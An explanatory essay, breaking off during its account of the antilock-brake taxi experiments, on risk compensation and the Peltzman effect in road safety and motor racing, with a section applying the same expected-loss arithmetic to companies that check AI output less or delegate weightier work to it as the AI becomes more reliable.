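# Risk compensation and the Peltzman effect as an analogy for trust in AI

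## What risk compensation is and how it is measured

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk after something becomes safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a climber with a rope may try a route he would not try without one. The added risk offsets some of the safety gained, sometimes all of it, and in a few recorded cases more than all of it. Most of the research is about road safety, but the idea applies wherever people can choose how much care to take. AI systems may be a recent example. As they make fewer mistakes, users may check the results less or hand over work in which a mistake would do more harm.

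James Gibson and Laurence Crooks described risk compensation in 1938, before it had that name. They argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns how quickly the car can now stop and keeps the same relative margin. A decade later the British statistician Reuben Smeed agreed that drivers would tend to respond this way, but saw no reason why accidents should always return to exactly their previous number. Leonard Evans, of the General Motors Research Laboratory, quotes both passages in a book chapter now online as Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). Most of the argument is still about Smeed's point, the size of the response.

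Three terms recur in that argument, and some make stronger claims than others. Risk compensation is any response in the direction of more risk, however small. The Peltzman effect is risk compensation as an explanation for why safety rules save fewer lives than engineers predicted. It is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car-safety rules made the argument famous. Anyone who invokes it has to show both that fewer lives were saved than predicted and that behaviour caused the shortfall. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) points out that Peltzman's theory leaves the size of the response open. By contrast, the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis holds that people keep to a target level of risk, so compensation is complete in the long run. Evidence of a small response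 would therefore support risk compensation and count against homeostasis.

The related term "behavioural adaptation" covers every change in behaviour that follows a safety measure, whether safer or riskier. Insurers use another related term, "moral hazard", to describe people taking less care because a policy covers the loss and the insurer cannot see what they do.

### Wilde's target and Adams's thermostat

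Wilde's theory starts from the amount of risk a person is willing to accept. *Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of workplace safety, describes the steps. Perceived costs and benefits set the target level of risk. A driver who is late, for example, has more to gain from speed. Drivers continually compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept and adjust their driving until the two match. Their combined actions produce the accident rate, which after some delay alters the risk they perceive. The target is outside this loop, like the setting on a thermostat. A slow boiler makes the temperature swing, but only a new setting, or a thermometer that always reads wrong in the same direction, changes the average permanently. On this view, better roads and cars cannot lower the accident rate for long, but rewards for accident-free driving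 can, because they change how much risk people want to take. Wilde measures the accident rate per hour on the road. If people drive twice as fast at the same risk per hour, the risk per kilometre halves, so a fall in deaths per kilometre does not by itself refute his theory.

The British geographer John Adams proposed a looser version, the "risk thermostat". In *Risky Business*, Adams (1999) says that everyone has a propensity to take risks, which differs between people and cultures, changes over time and responds to the rewards on offer. People also have a perception of danger, which they learn from their own and others' accidents. When propensity and perception fall out of balance, people change their behaviour to restore the balance. *Risk and Culture* (Adams, 2016) adds "cultural filters", meaning that people judge the same rewards and dangers differently depending on their attitudes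 to rules and to the group. Adams also considers how one person's thermostat affects another's. A truck driver can kill a cyclist, but the cyclist can do little to the truck. For Adams, the truck driver represents everyone who decides on the safety of products, workplaces or large buildings, is personally well protected from the results, and may take more risk without feeling any of it.

The main objection to a fixed target is that actual risks vary too much. Evans reports that deaths per unit of distance were over 800% higher on one class of American rural road than on urban interstate highways, and over 900% higher across all American travel in 1921 than in 1988. Converting these figures to accidents per hour would raise some differences and lower others, but he judges that it could not bring them anywhere near zero. Drivers know that a junction is more dangerous than the road between junctions,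 but they cannot make the two equally safe, just as a pilot cannot make landing as safe as cruising.

A defender of homeostasis can reply that the target itself fell between 1921 and 1988, but Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, a set of lecture slides, notes that on Wilde's theory any lasting fall in accidents must mean that the target has changed. Accident figures could then refute the theory only if someone measured the target separately, and Vrolix, following the Norwegian road-safety researcher Rune Elvik, observes that Wilde never explained how to do so. Adams's thermostat has the same weakness because its setting can move. British road deaths per vehicle-kilometre fell by 96% between 1950 and 2012, and Adams asks how much of the fall was due to engineers and legislators and how much to a change in people's minds, but his model is compatible with any answer.

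Supporters of Wilde often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped at once, apparently because drivers perceived more danger and took more care, and Vrolix reports that accident rates returned to their earlier level over about a year. This is good evidence that people respond to the risk they perceive, but weak evidence that they aim for a target level of risk. Driving on the right is about as dangerous as driving on the left once people are used to it, so the old accident rate would have returned under almost any theory.

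### Evans's feedback parameter

Evans sidesteps the dispute about motives and measures only the result. Engineers estimate the percentage by which a change will improve safety if everyone goes on behaving exactly as before. This is the expected safety change, and the improvement that actually follows is the realized one. Evans relates them by

realized safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

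where f, the feedback parameter, stands for everything that people do in response. Suppose that 100 people a year die in some kind of accident and that engineers expect a new device to cut the number to 80. The expected change is 20%. If f = -0.5, the realized change is half of that, and 90 people die.

| f | Realized safety change | Deaths | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | 25% | 75 | -25% |
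| 0 | 20% | 80 | 0% |
| -0.5 | 10% | 90 | 50% |
| -1 | 0% | 100 | 100% |
| -1.5 | -10% | 110 | 150% |

The offset in the last column is the share of the expected gain that changed behaviour cancels. It equals the expected gain minus the realized gain, divided by the expected gain. Under Evans's equation, this is 1 - (1 + f), or -f. In these terms, Wilde's theory is that f settles at -1. In the top row, people have become more careful, which can happen if a visible safety device reminds them of the danger.

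Evans sorted 24 comparisons from the traffic literature into ranges of f, because the data were generally too uncertain for exact values. For protective beams inside car doors, f is very close to zero, since most road users do not know the beams are there. For a 1976 experiment by Evans and Robert Herman, f is between 0 and -1. Drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters set the stationary car to accelerate either normally or sluggishly. Normal acceleration gave drivers an extra safety margin of 0.50 seconds, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three-quarters of that margin.

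Painted pedestrian crossings are among the cases below -1. In a five-year comparison of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings, cars hit 177 pedestrians at the marked ones and 31 at the others. More people used the marked crossings, but the rate per user was still about twice as high there. Evans attributes this to the paint giving pedestrians a sense of security that the drivers' behaviour did not justify.

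The value of f does not show what caused it, and Evans objected to the term "risk compensation" because it names an explanation when the data show only a discrepancy. In Israel, crashes increased after engineers made green traffic lights blink for the last two or three seconds to warn of the change to yellow. Drivers may have used the warning to get through the junction, which would be compensation, or the blinking may have forced a hurried decision that some of them then had to reverse. The engineers' forecast can also be wrong. If they expect a device to save 20 lives and it can save only 10, f is -0.5 even though nobody has changed their behaviour. The offset equals -f only if the forecast is sound and nothing else has changed in the meantime.

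Researchers therefore also observe behaviour directly. A Swedish team secretly measured speeds on a curve and found that cars with studded tyres went faster than cars without them, though not by enough to use up the extra grip. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) studied construction workers in a mixed-reality simulation of a roofing job, where they could take risks without danger of a real fall. These studies measure the cause more directly than accident totals do, but researchers must still work out how a given increase in speed or carelessness affects deaths and injuries.

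### When people compensate

James Hedlund, in a lecture to injury-prevention specialists in 2000, reviewed the evidence for and against the theory and proposed four conditions that govern whether compensation is likely. Vrolix gives each as a rule of thumb in the negative: where the condition fails, expect little or no compensation. Turned round, they are:

- The user notices the measure. The beams in car doors fail here, and brakes that the driver feels at every stop do not.
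- The measure affects the user, either physically, by making a task easier or less comfortable, or mentally, by making the user feel safer.
- The user has a reason to change, such as time to save or a pleasure to gain.
- The user is free to change. Drivers have a good deal of freedom, because the police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously. Someone who works under tight control has less.

The conditions interact, and they don't show how large a response will be. Elvik expects more compensation for measures that make an accident less likely than for measures that make its consequences milder. Evans interprets the traffic evidence in the same way. Drivers feel the grip of a tyre every day, whereas death in a crash is so improbable and abstract that reducing its likelihood hardly affects how they drive.

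A well-known thought experiment seems to point the other way. According to a recollection in Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, the economist Gordon Tullock told colleagues that, to reduce deaths, the government should require a dagger in the middle of every steering wheel, with its tip one inch from the driver's chest, so that nobody would take risks. (A reader's comment under Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* (2023) notes that Steven Landsburg credits the idea to another economist, Armen Alchian.) Evans himself agreed that people would drive more carefully if their car carried explosives set to go off at the smallest impact. Adams took this as an admission that the severity of a crash does influence behaviour, and asked why protection inside cars should be an exception.

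Evans answers that the explosives turn death from a distant abstraction into a real possibility on any trip, and the spike does the same. The spike example strongly supports the idea that people will respond to a change in consequences if the change is large and hard to ignore. It doesn't provide a value of f for an ordinary safety device, which changes the consequences much less and which drivers soon stop thinking about.

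The spike could increase deaths even if it made drivers more careful. If it made every crash ten times as deadly, 100 deaths a year would become 1,000 if nobody drove differently. If frightened drivers then had half as many crashes, 500 people would die each year. That is five times as many as before, even though drivers would have avoided more than half of the expected increase (f is about -0.56). To keep deaths at 100, they would have to avoid nine in every ten crashes.

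### The same arithmetic for an AI system

Suppose a company uses an AI system to approve refunds. The system gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs the company $1,000 on average. The expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by its average cost, is $10 per refund. A new version gets 0.2% wrong, which reduces the expected loss to $2 if the company changes nothing else. But a manager who sees the improvement may let the system handle larger refunds, which raises the stakes (the amount lost when a task goes wrong).

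| | Chance of failure | Cost of a failure | Expected loss per task | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | |
| New system, same work | 0.2% | $1,000 | $2 | 0% |
| New system, weightier work | 0.2% | $2,500 | $5 | 37.5% |
| | 0.2% | $5,000 | $10 | 100% |
| | 0.2% | $8,000 | $16 | 175% |

The expected gain is $8 a task. Taking on work where a failure costs $2,500 adds $3 a task back to the expected loss, and work where a failure costs $8,000 adds back $14. In general, if a system fails 1/r as often and each failure costs k times as much, the offset, meaning the added loss as a share of the expected gain, is (k - 1)/(r - 1). The whole gain is lost when k equals r, so if a system fails one-fifth as often, the expected loss per task returns to its original level when each failure costs five times as much.

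A company can compensate by checking less as well as by raising the stakes. Suppose the old system got 5% of its decisions wrong and a reviewer caught four out of five errors, leaving the 1% error rate. The new system gets 1% wrong, and the same review reduces that to 0.2%. If the company drops the review, 1% of decisions go out wrong again, so the expected loss returns to $10 and the offset is 100%, even though the stakes haven't changed. If it reviews every second decision, the expected loss is $6 and the offset is 50%.

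The company can also hand over more tasks of the same kind. A hundred tasks a month at $10 each cost $1,000 in expected losses under the old system, and 500 tasks at $2 each cost the same under the new one. No task has become riskier, and an auditor who looked only at the failure rate would see a clear improvement. This is similar to the difference between measuring deaths per kilometre and measuring them per hour or per head. Increases in the number of tasks and in the stakes also multiply each other, so twice as many tasks at two and a half times the stakes are enough to cancel a fivefold improvement.

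The effect of the extra delegation on overall safety depends on who did the work before. If people handled the other 400 refunds and got 1% of them wrong at $1,000 each, those refunds used to cost $4,000 a month in expected losses and now cost $800. The company is then safer overall, even though the system's own losses have not fallen. If nobody did the work before, or if people did it almost without error, the extra delegation raises the company's total losses. The same applies to weightier tasks, so a fair estimate of the offset has to add up the expected losses over all the tasks, including the ones that people kept or gave up. Even a full offset may be sensible if a company gets much more work done at the old level of risk. It is harder to defend when the losses fall on customers who had no part in the decision, as with Adams's truck driver and the cyclist.

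In all these examples somebody makes a deliberate choice, such as a manager who looks at the error rate and cancels the review. In automation complacency, by contrast, people watch an automated system less closely because it usually works, often without deciding to. The reviewer still opens every refund, but after weeks of correct ones she reads them less carefully. Greater reliability strengthens this habit because reviewers find errors less often. A reviewer who catches every error has less than a 1% chance of finding none in a hundred decisions if 5% are wrong, but a 37% chance if 1% are wrong.

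The manager's choice and the reviewer's complacency can produce the same offset, since Evans's f measures only the outcome, but they arise under different conditions. The manager's choice fits Hedlund's list because she has noticed the improvement, has money to save and is free to act. A reviewer can become complacent without having heard of any improvement, and can do so just as easily with a system that has always been fairly reliable as with one that has recently become so. Complacency is therefore part of risk compensation only where a gain in reliability causes it or makes it worse. The distinction also affects the remedy, because a manager who learns what the missed errors cost can reinstate the review, whereas a complacent reviewer may believe that she never stopped checking.

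## Seat belts and the first American car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the American government required a set of safety features in new cars. Econlib lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. The brakes help a driver avoid a crash, while the other features only improve the odds of surviving one.

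The rules applied to manufacturers, and for years nobody had to wear the belts. New York passed the first state law requiring it in December 1984. Only 19% of Americans wore a belt in 1985 (Maheshri and Winston, 2026, *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*). The belts therefore protected a minority, while the padding and the steering column protected even people who made no effort to be safe.

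### Peltzman's projection

To find out how many lives the rules had saved, Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without them. He took figures from the years before the rules, worked out how the death rate had varied with economic and other conditions, and projected it forward. If the safety features had worked as engineers expected, the actual death rate should have dropped below the projection. In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview for the Chicago Booth business school's magazine, he recalls giving the calculation to a research assistant, who could not find any benefit.

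Peltzman also separated the deaths of people in cars from the deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A padded dashboard cannot help a pedestrian. If more pedestrians die after cars become safer for their occupants, a likely reason is that people are driving differently. That was the pattern he reported. As Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarizes it, extra deaths outside cars cancelled the benefit to the people inside. Maheshri and Winston put Peltzman's overall estimate at a 0% reduction in deaths, which is an offset of 100%. (In the interview he describes the balance a little differently: there were more accidents, each of them less harmful, and the number of drivers killed stayed the same.)

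He argued that drivers choose their level of what he called "driving intensity". Driving faster or overtaking more boldly saves a driver time, which he can use to earn money, but raises his chance of a crash. When the car protects him better, he loses less in a crash, so he drives more intensely. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, applies the same idea to a single journey. The motorist cares about both safety and time, so he gives up some of the extra safety to arrive sooner.

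The theory predicts different results for occupants and pedestrians. Suppose the new features reduce occupant deaths per crash by 20%. If drivers then have 10% more crashes, 12% fewer occupants die (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88), but 10% more pedestrians do. If drivers have 25% more crashes, as many occupants die as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and 25% more pedestrians die. Pedestrian deaths are therefore a more sensitive test of driving behaviour than total deaths.

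Peltzman's conclusion about behaviour was fairly cautious. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), the version he wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, he called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". He reasoned that if car buyers would have demanded equally safe cars without the rules, the rules would not have changed the harm from an accident, and drivers would have had no new reason to take risks. Since drivers did seem to take more risks, he thought it plausible that the rules had made accidents less harmful than the market alone would have.

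It is unclear how drivers could have responded so strongly to these features. An energy-absorbing steering column looks much like any other, and most people left their belts unfastened. Much of the package hardly meets Hedlund's first condition, that the user notices the measure. Drivers may have had a general impression that new cars were safer, but that seems a weak cause for a response large enough to cancel the whole safety gain.

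### Why the replies disagreed

Robertson rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. He cited research finding that belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes, and he argued that data Peltzman had left out showed that the standards were effective. He also found no empirical support for the theory of driver behaviour. The research on people in crashes does not settle the matter, because Peltzman accepted that the new cars protected their occupants better in a crash but claimed that there were more crashes.

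Later economists worked with statistics closer to Peltzman's own. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, analysed changes in deaths over time and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering effects of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with a richer data set and concluded that the rules had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no offset. Within ten years, researchers using much the same approach had variously concluded that drivers offset all, some or almost none of the gain.

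Much of the difficulty is in projecting what the death rate would have been without the rules. According to Maheshri and Winston, the rate of car deaths in the United States fell by about 3% a year on average from 1920 to 2010, so it would probably have fallen after the 1960s anyway. Suppose the rate was 100 in one year and 81 seven years later. A researcher who assumes it would have fallen by 3% a year without the rules will project 81 and conclude that they did nothing. One who assumes 2% will project 87 and conclude that the rules cut deaths by 7%. One who assumes 4% will project 75 and conclude that they increased deaths by 8%. All three use the same recorded deaths, but they reach different conclusions because their assumptions differ by one or two percentage points about a trend that nobody could observe once the rules had come in.

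National figures give little help in choosing between them, because there is only one death rate a year and the rules took effect across the country, leaving no group of states without the rules for comparison. Before-and-after comparisons also cannot separate a law's effect from the effects of other laws, publicity campaigns and technical changes in the same years, as Cohen and Einav (2003) point out in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* about later studies of belt laws.

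The results also depend on the form of the equation. For instance, a researcher has to decide whether a change in income adds a fixed number of deaths or a fixed percentage, and over a long period the two assumptions lead to different projections. In *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, a 1992 working paper published the following year, Chirinko and Harper found that this choice played a prominent part in the results, as did their assumptions about how drivers perceive risk. They estimated that offsetting behaviour was large enough to matter and weakened the effect of regulation on total deaths, but described the estimate as imprecise.

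Keeler tried to overcome the shortage of data by using figures from 2,627 counties for both 1970 and 1980. He could control for education, alcohol consumption, population density, distance from a hospital and many other factors. To measure regulation, he gave cars from before 1966 a value of 1 and cars from the late 1970s a value of 0.6, the government's estimate of their relative danger. He then averaged these values for each state, weighting them by how far cars of each age were driven. None of the estimated effects of regulation was statistically significant, which Keeler took as some support for the offset hypothesis.

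Keeler's estimates are too imprecise to support it. If deaths had followed his index exactly, as the engineers would have expected, its coefficient (the change in the logarithm of the death rate for each unit of the index) should have been between 1 and 1.7. For thinly populated counties, he estimated 18.6 in 1970 (standard error 25.9) and 15.0 in 1980 (standard error 22.0). These estimates are consistent with the full engineering gain, no gain or a large loss. Keeler had data on thousands of counties, but every county in a state shared one value of the index, and the mix of old and new cars probably differed little between states.

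Keeler's results for speed limits are more definite. In 1970, when limits still varied, lower limits were associated with fewer deaths in densely populated counties but not in rural ones. Rural drivers may have compensated by accelerating, braking and cornering harder, or they may have ignored the limit. Differences in speed between cars may also matter more than average speed. Keeler mentions all three explanations but has no way to choose among them.

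Peltzman no longer defends the 1975 estimate in detail. In Peltzman and Strong, he calls the research "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He stands by the theory and says his critics argue only about the size of the response in particular cases. That is true of Crandall and Graham, but Robertson also attacked the theory. Peltzman also says he never advised anyone not to wear a belt, and that people who think he did have misunderstood him completely.

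### Laws that made people wear belts

State belt laws gave researchers a better test than the rules of the 1960s. Every state except New Hampshire brought in a general belt law between the end of 1984 and 1997. Because they did so at different times, researchers could use the states that had not yet acted to estimate what would have happened without a law. The laws also targeted belt use, which drivers could hardly fail to notice. Some laws let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), while others allowed a fine only if the police had stopped the driver for another offence (secondary enforcement).

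Early studies of these laws disagreed nearly as much as the studies of the car standards had. Cohen and Einav list several that found more deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars. In New Jersey, Peter Asch and colleagues found fewer deaths per accident but more accidents, as Peltzman's theory predicts. Garbacz, who had found almost no offset in 1985, published papers in the early 1990s in which higher belt use was associated with as many deaths or more.

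Cohen and Einav thought the studies of belt use had partly reversed cause and effect. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a state with icy roads may have both high belt use and many deaths, and a simple comparison will make belts look harmful. To deal with this, Cohen and Einav collected figures on belt use and deaths for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 and analysed them in three ways. The table gives the change in deaths per mile travelled associated with a 10% increase in belt use (from 50% of people to 55%, for example).

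| Comparison | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Within each state over time | -0.5% | -1.2% |
| Within each state, using only the changes in belt use that the laws explain | -1.3% | -0.4% |

The top row reproduces the kind of result that had led Garbacz and others to accept compensation. That result disappears when each state is compared only with its own past. But a state may campaign for belt use after a year with many deaths, so the bottom row uses the laws to isolate changes in belt use unrelated to recent deaths, a method called instrumental variables. This works only if the timing of the laws did not depend on deaths. Cohen and Einav argue that the timing depended mostly on the legislative calendar and disputes about individual rights, and they found no sign that changes in deaths had prompted the laws.

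In the bottom row, seat belts save the people who wear them, and their effect on everyone else is too small to distinguish from zero. Cohen and Einav repeated the test for pedestrians alone and for the number of accidents in 17 states. Neither test gave significant evidence of risk compensation.

A modest response is still possible. Allowing for statistical error, a 10% increase in belt use could have gone with anything from 2.8% fewer deaths outside cars to 2.0% more. About 35,000 people a year died in cars during this period and about 5,000 outside them. On those figures, the bottom row implies about 465 lives saved in cars and at most about 100 lost outside them. Extra danger to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists could therefore have offset up to about a fifth of the saving.

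When Cohen and Einav related deaths directly to the laws, leaving out belt use, primary enforcement was associated with about 9% more deaths among people outside cars. The effect was significant when they used the logarithm of the death rate but disappeared when they used the death rate itself. They called the result a puzzle and suspected that something other than belts was responsible.

Two decades later, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced these estimates in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and extended the data to 2019. By then, another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They also used a newer statistical method, because the standard one can mislead when a law's effect changes over time or differs between states. Primary laws reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. In the main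 results, deaths outside cars did not change.

A few of the alternative calculations did point towards compensation. The 9% puzzle came back when Anderson and colleagues used logarithms for the original period, but it was no longer statistically significant when they added the later years. When they gave populous states more weight, a move from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three calculations out of four. These exceptions are a reason not to set the offset at exactly zero, but they are too inconsistent to show how large it was.

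Anderson and colleagues also tracked the effect of primary laws year by year, which tests the claim in Wilde's homeostasis theory that compensation becomes complete in the long run. If he were right, deaths in cars should have fallen when a law came in and then climbed back as drivers adjusted. Instead, the reduction grew from 5% in the first year to nearly 9% after four years or more by the standard method, and from about 4% to about 8% by the newer method.

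### What studies of crashes leave out

Maheshri and Winston think that most research on car safety cannot measure compensation. A person's chance of dying on the road is the chance of having a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it. Crash tests measure only the second factor. So do studies based on police reports, because the reports cover only drivers who crashed. Evans, for example, compared belted and unbelted people who were in the same car when it crashed, and estimated that a belt reduces the risk of death by 42%. If the belt also made its wearer more likely to crash, this method would not detect it.

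Maheshri and Winston argue that watching drivers directly also has problems. On a test track, people face little of the physical and financial risk that shapes their driving elsewhere. Cameras in ordinary cars record real journeys, but drivers may behave better when they know about the camera, and people who agree to have one may already be more careful than average. Maheshri and Winston therefore prefer figures for whole populations, such as those of Cohen and Einav, which include everyone who did not crash.

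They support their case by comparing published estimates. Studies of crashes put the reduction in deaths at about 40% to 60%, while most studies of whole populations put it at 4% to 9%. They attribute the difference to bias in the crash studies, which do not account for drivers' behaviour. They acknowledge that the studies measure different things but give this too little weight. The crash studies estimate the benefit to a person who wears a belt in a crash, while the population studies estimate the benefit to a whole state of a law that persuades some additional people to wear one.

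The two can be put on the same footing. On average about 31% of people in front seats wore belts before the state laws, and Cohen and Einav estimate that primary enforcement added 22 percentage points. Suppose that a belt reduces the risk of death by 45% and that everyone is equally likely to crash. The expected fall in deaths is then

1 - (1 - 0.45 × 0.53) / (1 - 0.45 × 0.31) = 11.5%

For secondary enforcement, which added 11 points, it is about 6%. Most of the gap between 45% and 5% therefore comes from how many people started wearing seat belts, not from how they drove afterwards.

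Some of the gap remains. Primary laws reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%, while a simple calculation predicts 11.5%, so between a fifth and a little over half of the expected reduction did not occur. Cohen and Einav found a similar shortfall in a government forecast that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would prevent 5,536 deaths a year. They expected it to prevent only 1,500 to 3,000.

Compensation is one possible reason that belt laws saved fewer lives than the government forecast, but two other explanations don't require anyone to have driven differently because of a belt. The most reckless drivers are the least likely to obey a belt law, so the people who start wearing belts are those who needed them least. Cohen and Einav cite several studies in which cautious people were more likely to comply. They also attribute the government's overestimate to its measure of belt use, which came from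 drivers in fatal crashes rather than from roadside observers.

Deaths outside cars help show how much of the shortfall compensation could explain. If compensation had cancelled half of the expected gain, the newly belted drivers would have had to crash about 40% more often than before. They were 22% of all drivers, so crashes overall would have risen by about 9%, and deaths among pedestrians and cyclists presumably by a similar amount. Cohen and Einav's unexplained result is about that size, which is a reason to take it seriously. But most of the estimates from the longer period show no such rise, so compensation probably cancelled much less than half of the expected gain.

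Maheshri and Winston also note that belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while annual road deaths fell by only about 2%. They concede that this comparison holds nothing else constant. Any increase in traffic or distracted driving over those years would hide part of the belts' effect.

They even call the crash studies useless for policy, since a car that does well in a laboratory might encourage enough recklessness to kill more people on the road. That is possible in principle, but the crash studies show how strong the response would have to be. If a belt reduces the risk of dying in a crash by 45%, its wearer would have to crash 82% more often to lose the whole benefit. Calculating an offset with Evans's formula also requires the expected gain, which comes from the crash studies.

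Maheshri and Winston think the states brought in belt laws too early, because the benefit was smaller than promised and many people found belts a nuisance. In a 1984 Gallup poll, nearly two-thirds of the public opposed the laws. Whether the nuisance outweighed the benefit is a separate question from the size of the offset. Cohen and Einav estimate that each additional percentage point of belt use across the country saves 136 lives a year, so the 22 points that primary enforcement adds would save about 3,000 a year.

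### Motor racing

On public roads, many minor crashes go unreported, and nobody knows how carefully the drivers who did not crash were driving. Motor racing avoids some of these problems, partly because officials and spectators are unlikely to miss a crash. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains that in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled and the safety equipment is compulsory. The organizers also avoid racing in the wet. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal, in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), that he could in effect watch the same drivers on the same tracks as the safety of their cars changed.

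Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR races from 1972 to 1993 and found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Accidents and cautions (periods when officials slow the field because of danger on the track) increased. But according to the New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, a driver's chance of injury still fell, so the recklessness offset only part of the added safety.

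In the same year, NASCAR was introducing a safer car, the Car of Tomorrow, and Jayski reported Nesbit's forecast about it in *Study* (2007). Nesbit expected accidents to rise at first because drivers and crews had to get used to an unfamiliar vehicle. Once they had, he expected the crash rate to settle at a higher level than before because of risk compensation. A study that compared only the last season of the old car with the first season of the new one would mix the two effects and overstate the compensation.

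Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, examined NASCAR races before and after one major safety rule. Accidents on the track increased, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews. Like the pedestrians in Peltzman's analysis, they are exposed to the crashes but gain nothing from a device that protects the driver, so a rule that makes the driver safer can leave them worse off.

The largest offset comes from Formula One. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of about 100%. Few drivers compete in Formula One, so a few more or fewer accidents could change this estimate considerably.

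Potter also found that drivers responded more strongly when he looked only at changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. Elvik and Evans expect the opposite on ordinary roads, where a fatal crash seems unlikely. A fatal crash is much more likely at racing speeds, so drivers have good reason to think about whether they would survive a crash.

We should expect more compensation on a racetrack than on a road. A racing driver who uses the protection of safety equipment to drive faster gains places, and his job is to win, whereas a commuter who does the same with a seat belt saves only a few minutes. If the driver's rivals use the same equipment to brake later and pass more aggressively, he must do so too or fall behind, even if he would have preferred to keep the extra safety. He also has more freedom to respond because he can't be ticketed for speeding. In Hedlund's terms,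 he has an unusually strong motive to compensate and unusual freedom to do so. The racing studies are therefore good evidence that compensation occurs among skilled people who know the risks, but they probably overstate its size for everyone else.

### The size of the offset

For the car standards of the 1960s, published estimates range from almost no offset to 100%, and the national data are too weak to narrow that range much. The evidence on belt laws is better and supports an offset between zero and about half. The lower part of that range is more likely because deaths outside cars did not rise consistently and the reduction in deaths inside cars did not fade. In racing, the offset was partial in NASCAR and about 100% in Formula One between 1963 and 1973. Some studies found that higher belt use was associated with more deaths, which implies an offset above 100%. Cohen and Einav obtained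 the same result, but it disappeared when they accounted for people buckling up where the roads are dangerous.

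## Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes (ABS) help drivers avoid a crash, unlike seat belts, which protect people during one. Elvik expects drivers to compensate more for measures that help them avoid crashes, and a driver with better brakes can easily save time by following more closely or braking later. Carmakers introduced ABS gradually, so researchers could compare cars with and without it in the same years instead of projecting a national trend, as Peltzman had to.

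When a driver brakes very hard, the wheels can lock, which means they stop turning while the car is still moving. The tyres then slide, and the car carries straight on even if the driver turns the steering wheel. An antilock braking system (ABS) detects that a wheel is about to lock, then rapidly releases and reapplies the brake to keep the wheel turning. The driver can therefore brake with full force and still steer around an obstacle. Drivers of older cars learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads so that the wheels would not lock, but with ABS the right method is to press hard and keep pressing, even if the pedal shudders.

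Antilock brakes (ABS) worked well on test tracks. In tests by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cars with ABS stopped in a shorter distance on most surfaces and were almost always more stable, but on loose gravel their stopping distances were 27.2% longer on average (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, 2001). Earlier track tests had also favoured ABS, and brake experts expected it to make crashes rarer and milder. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) cites a German study of past accidents which predicted that severe crashes would fall by 10% to 15% if every car had ABS.

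### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

People who choose a car with ABS may differ from people who do not, so a difference in accidents between the two groups may come from the drivers rather than the brakes. In the early 1980s, when ABS was still uncommon, a German team avoided this problem by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to taxis with and without ABS. The taxis were otherwise identical. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes the experiment. The team was testing Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, under which ABS should bring no lasting fall in accidents.

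The team collected accident records from 1981 to 1983. According to Vrolix, the taxis with ABS had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a further year of records, the two groups did not differ in the number or severity of their accidents, but the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads, where ABS should help most.

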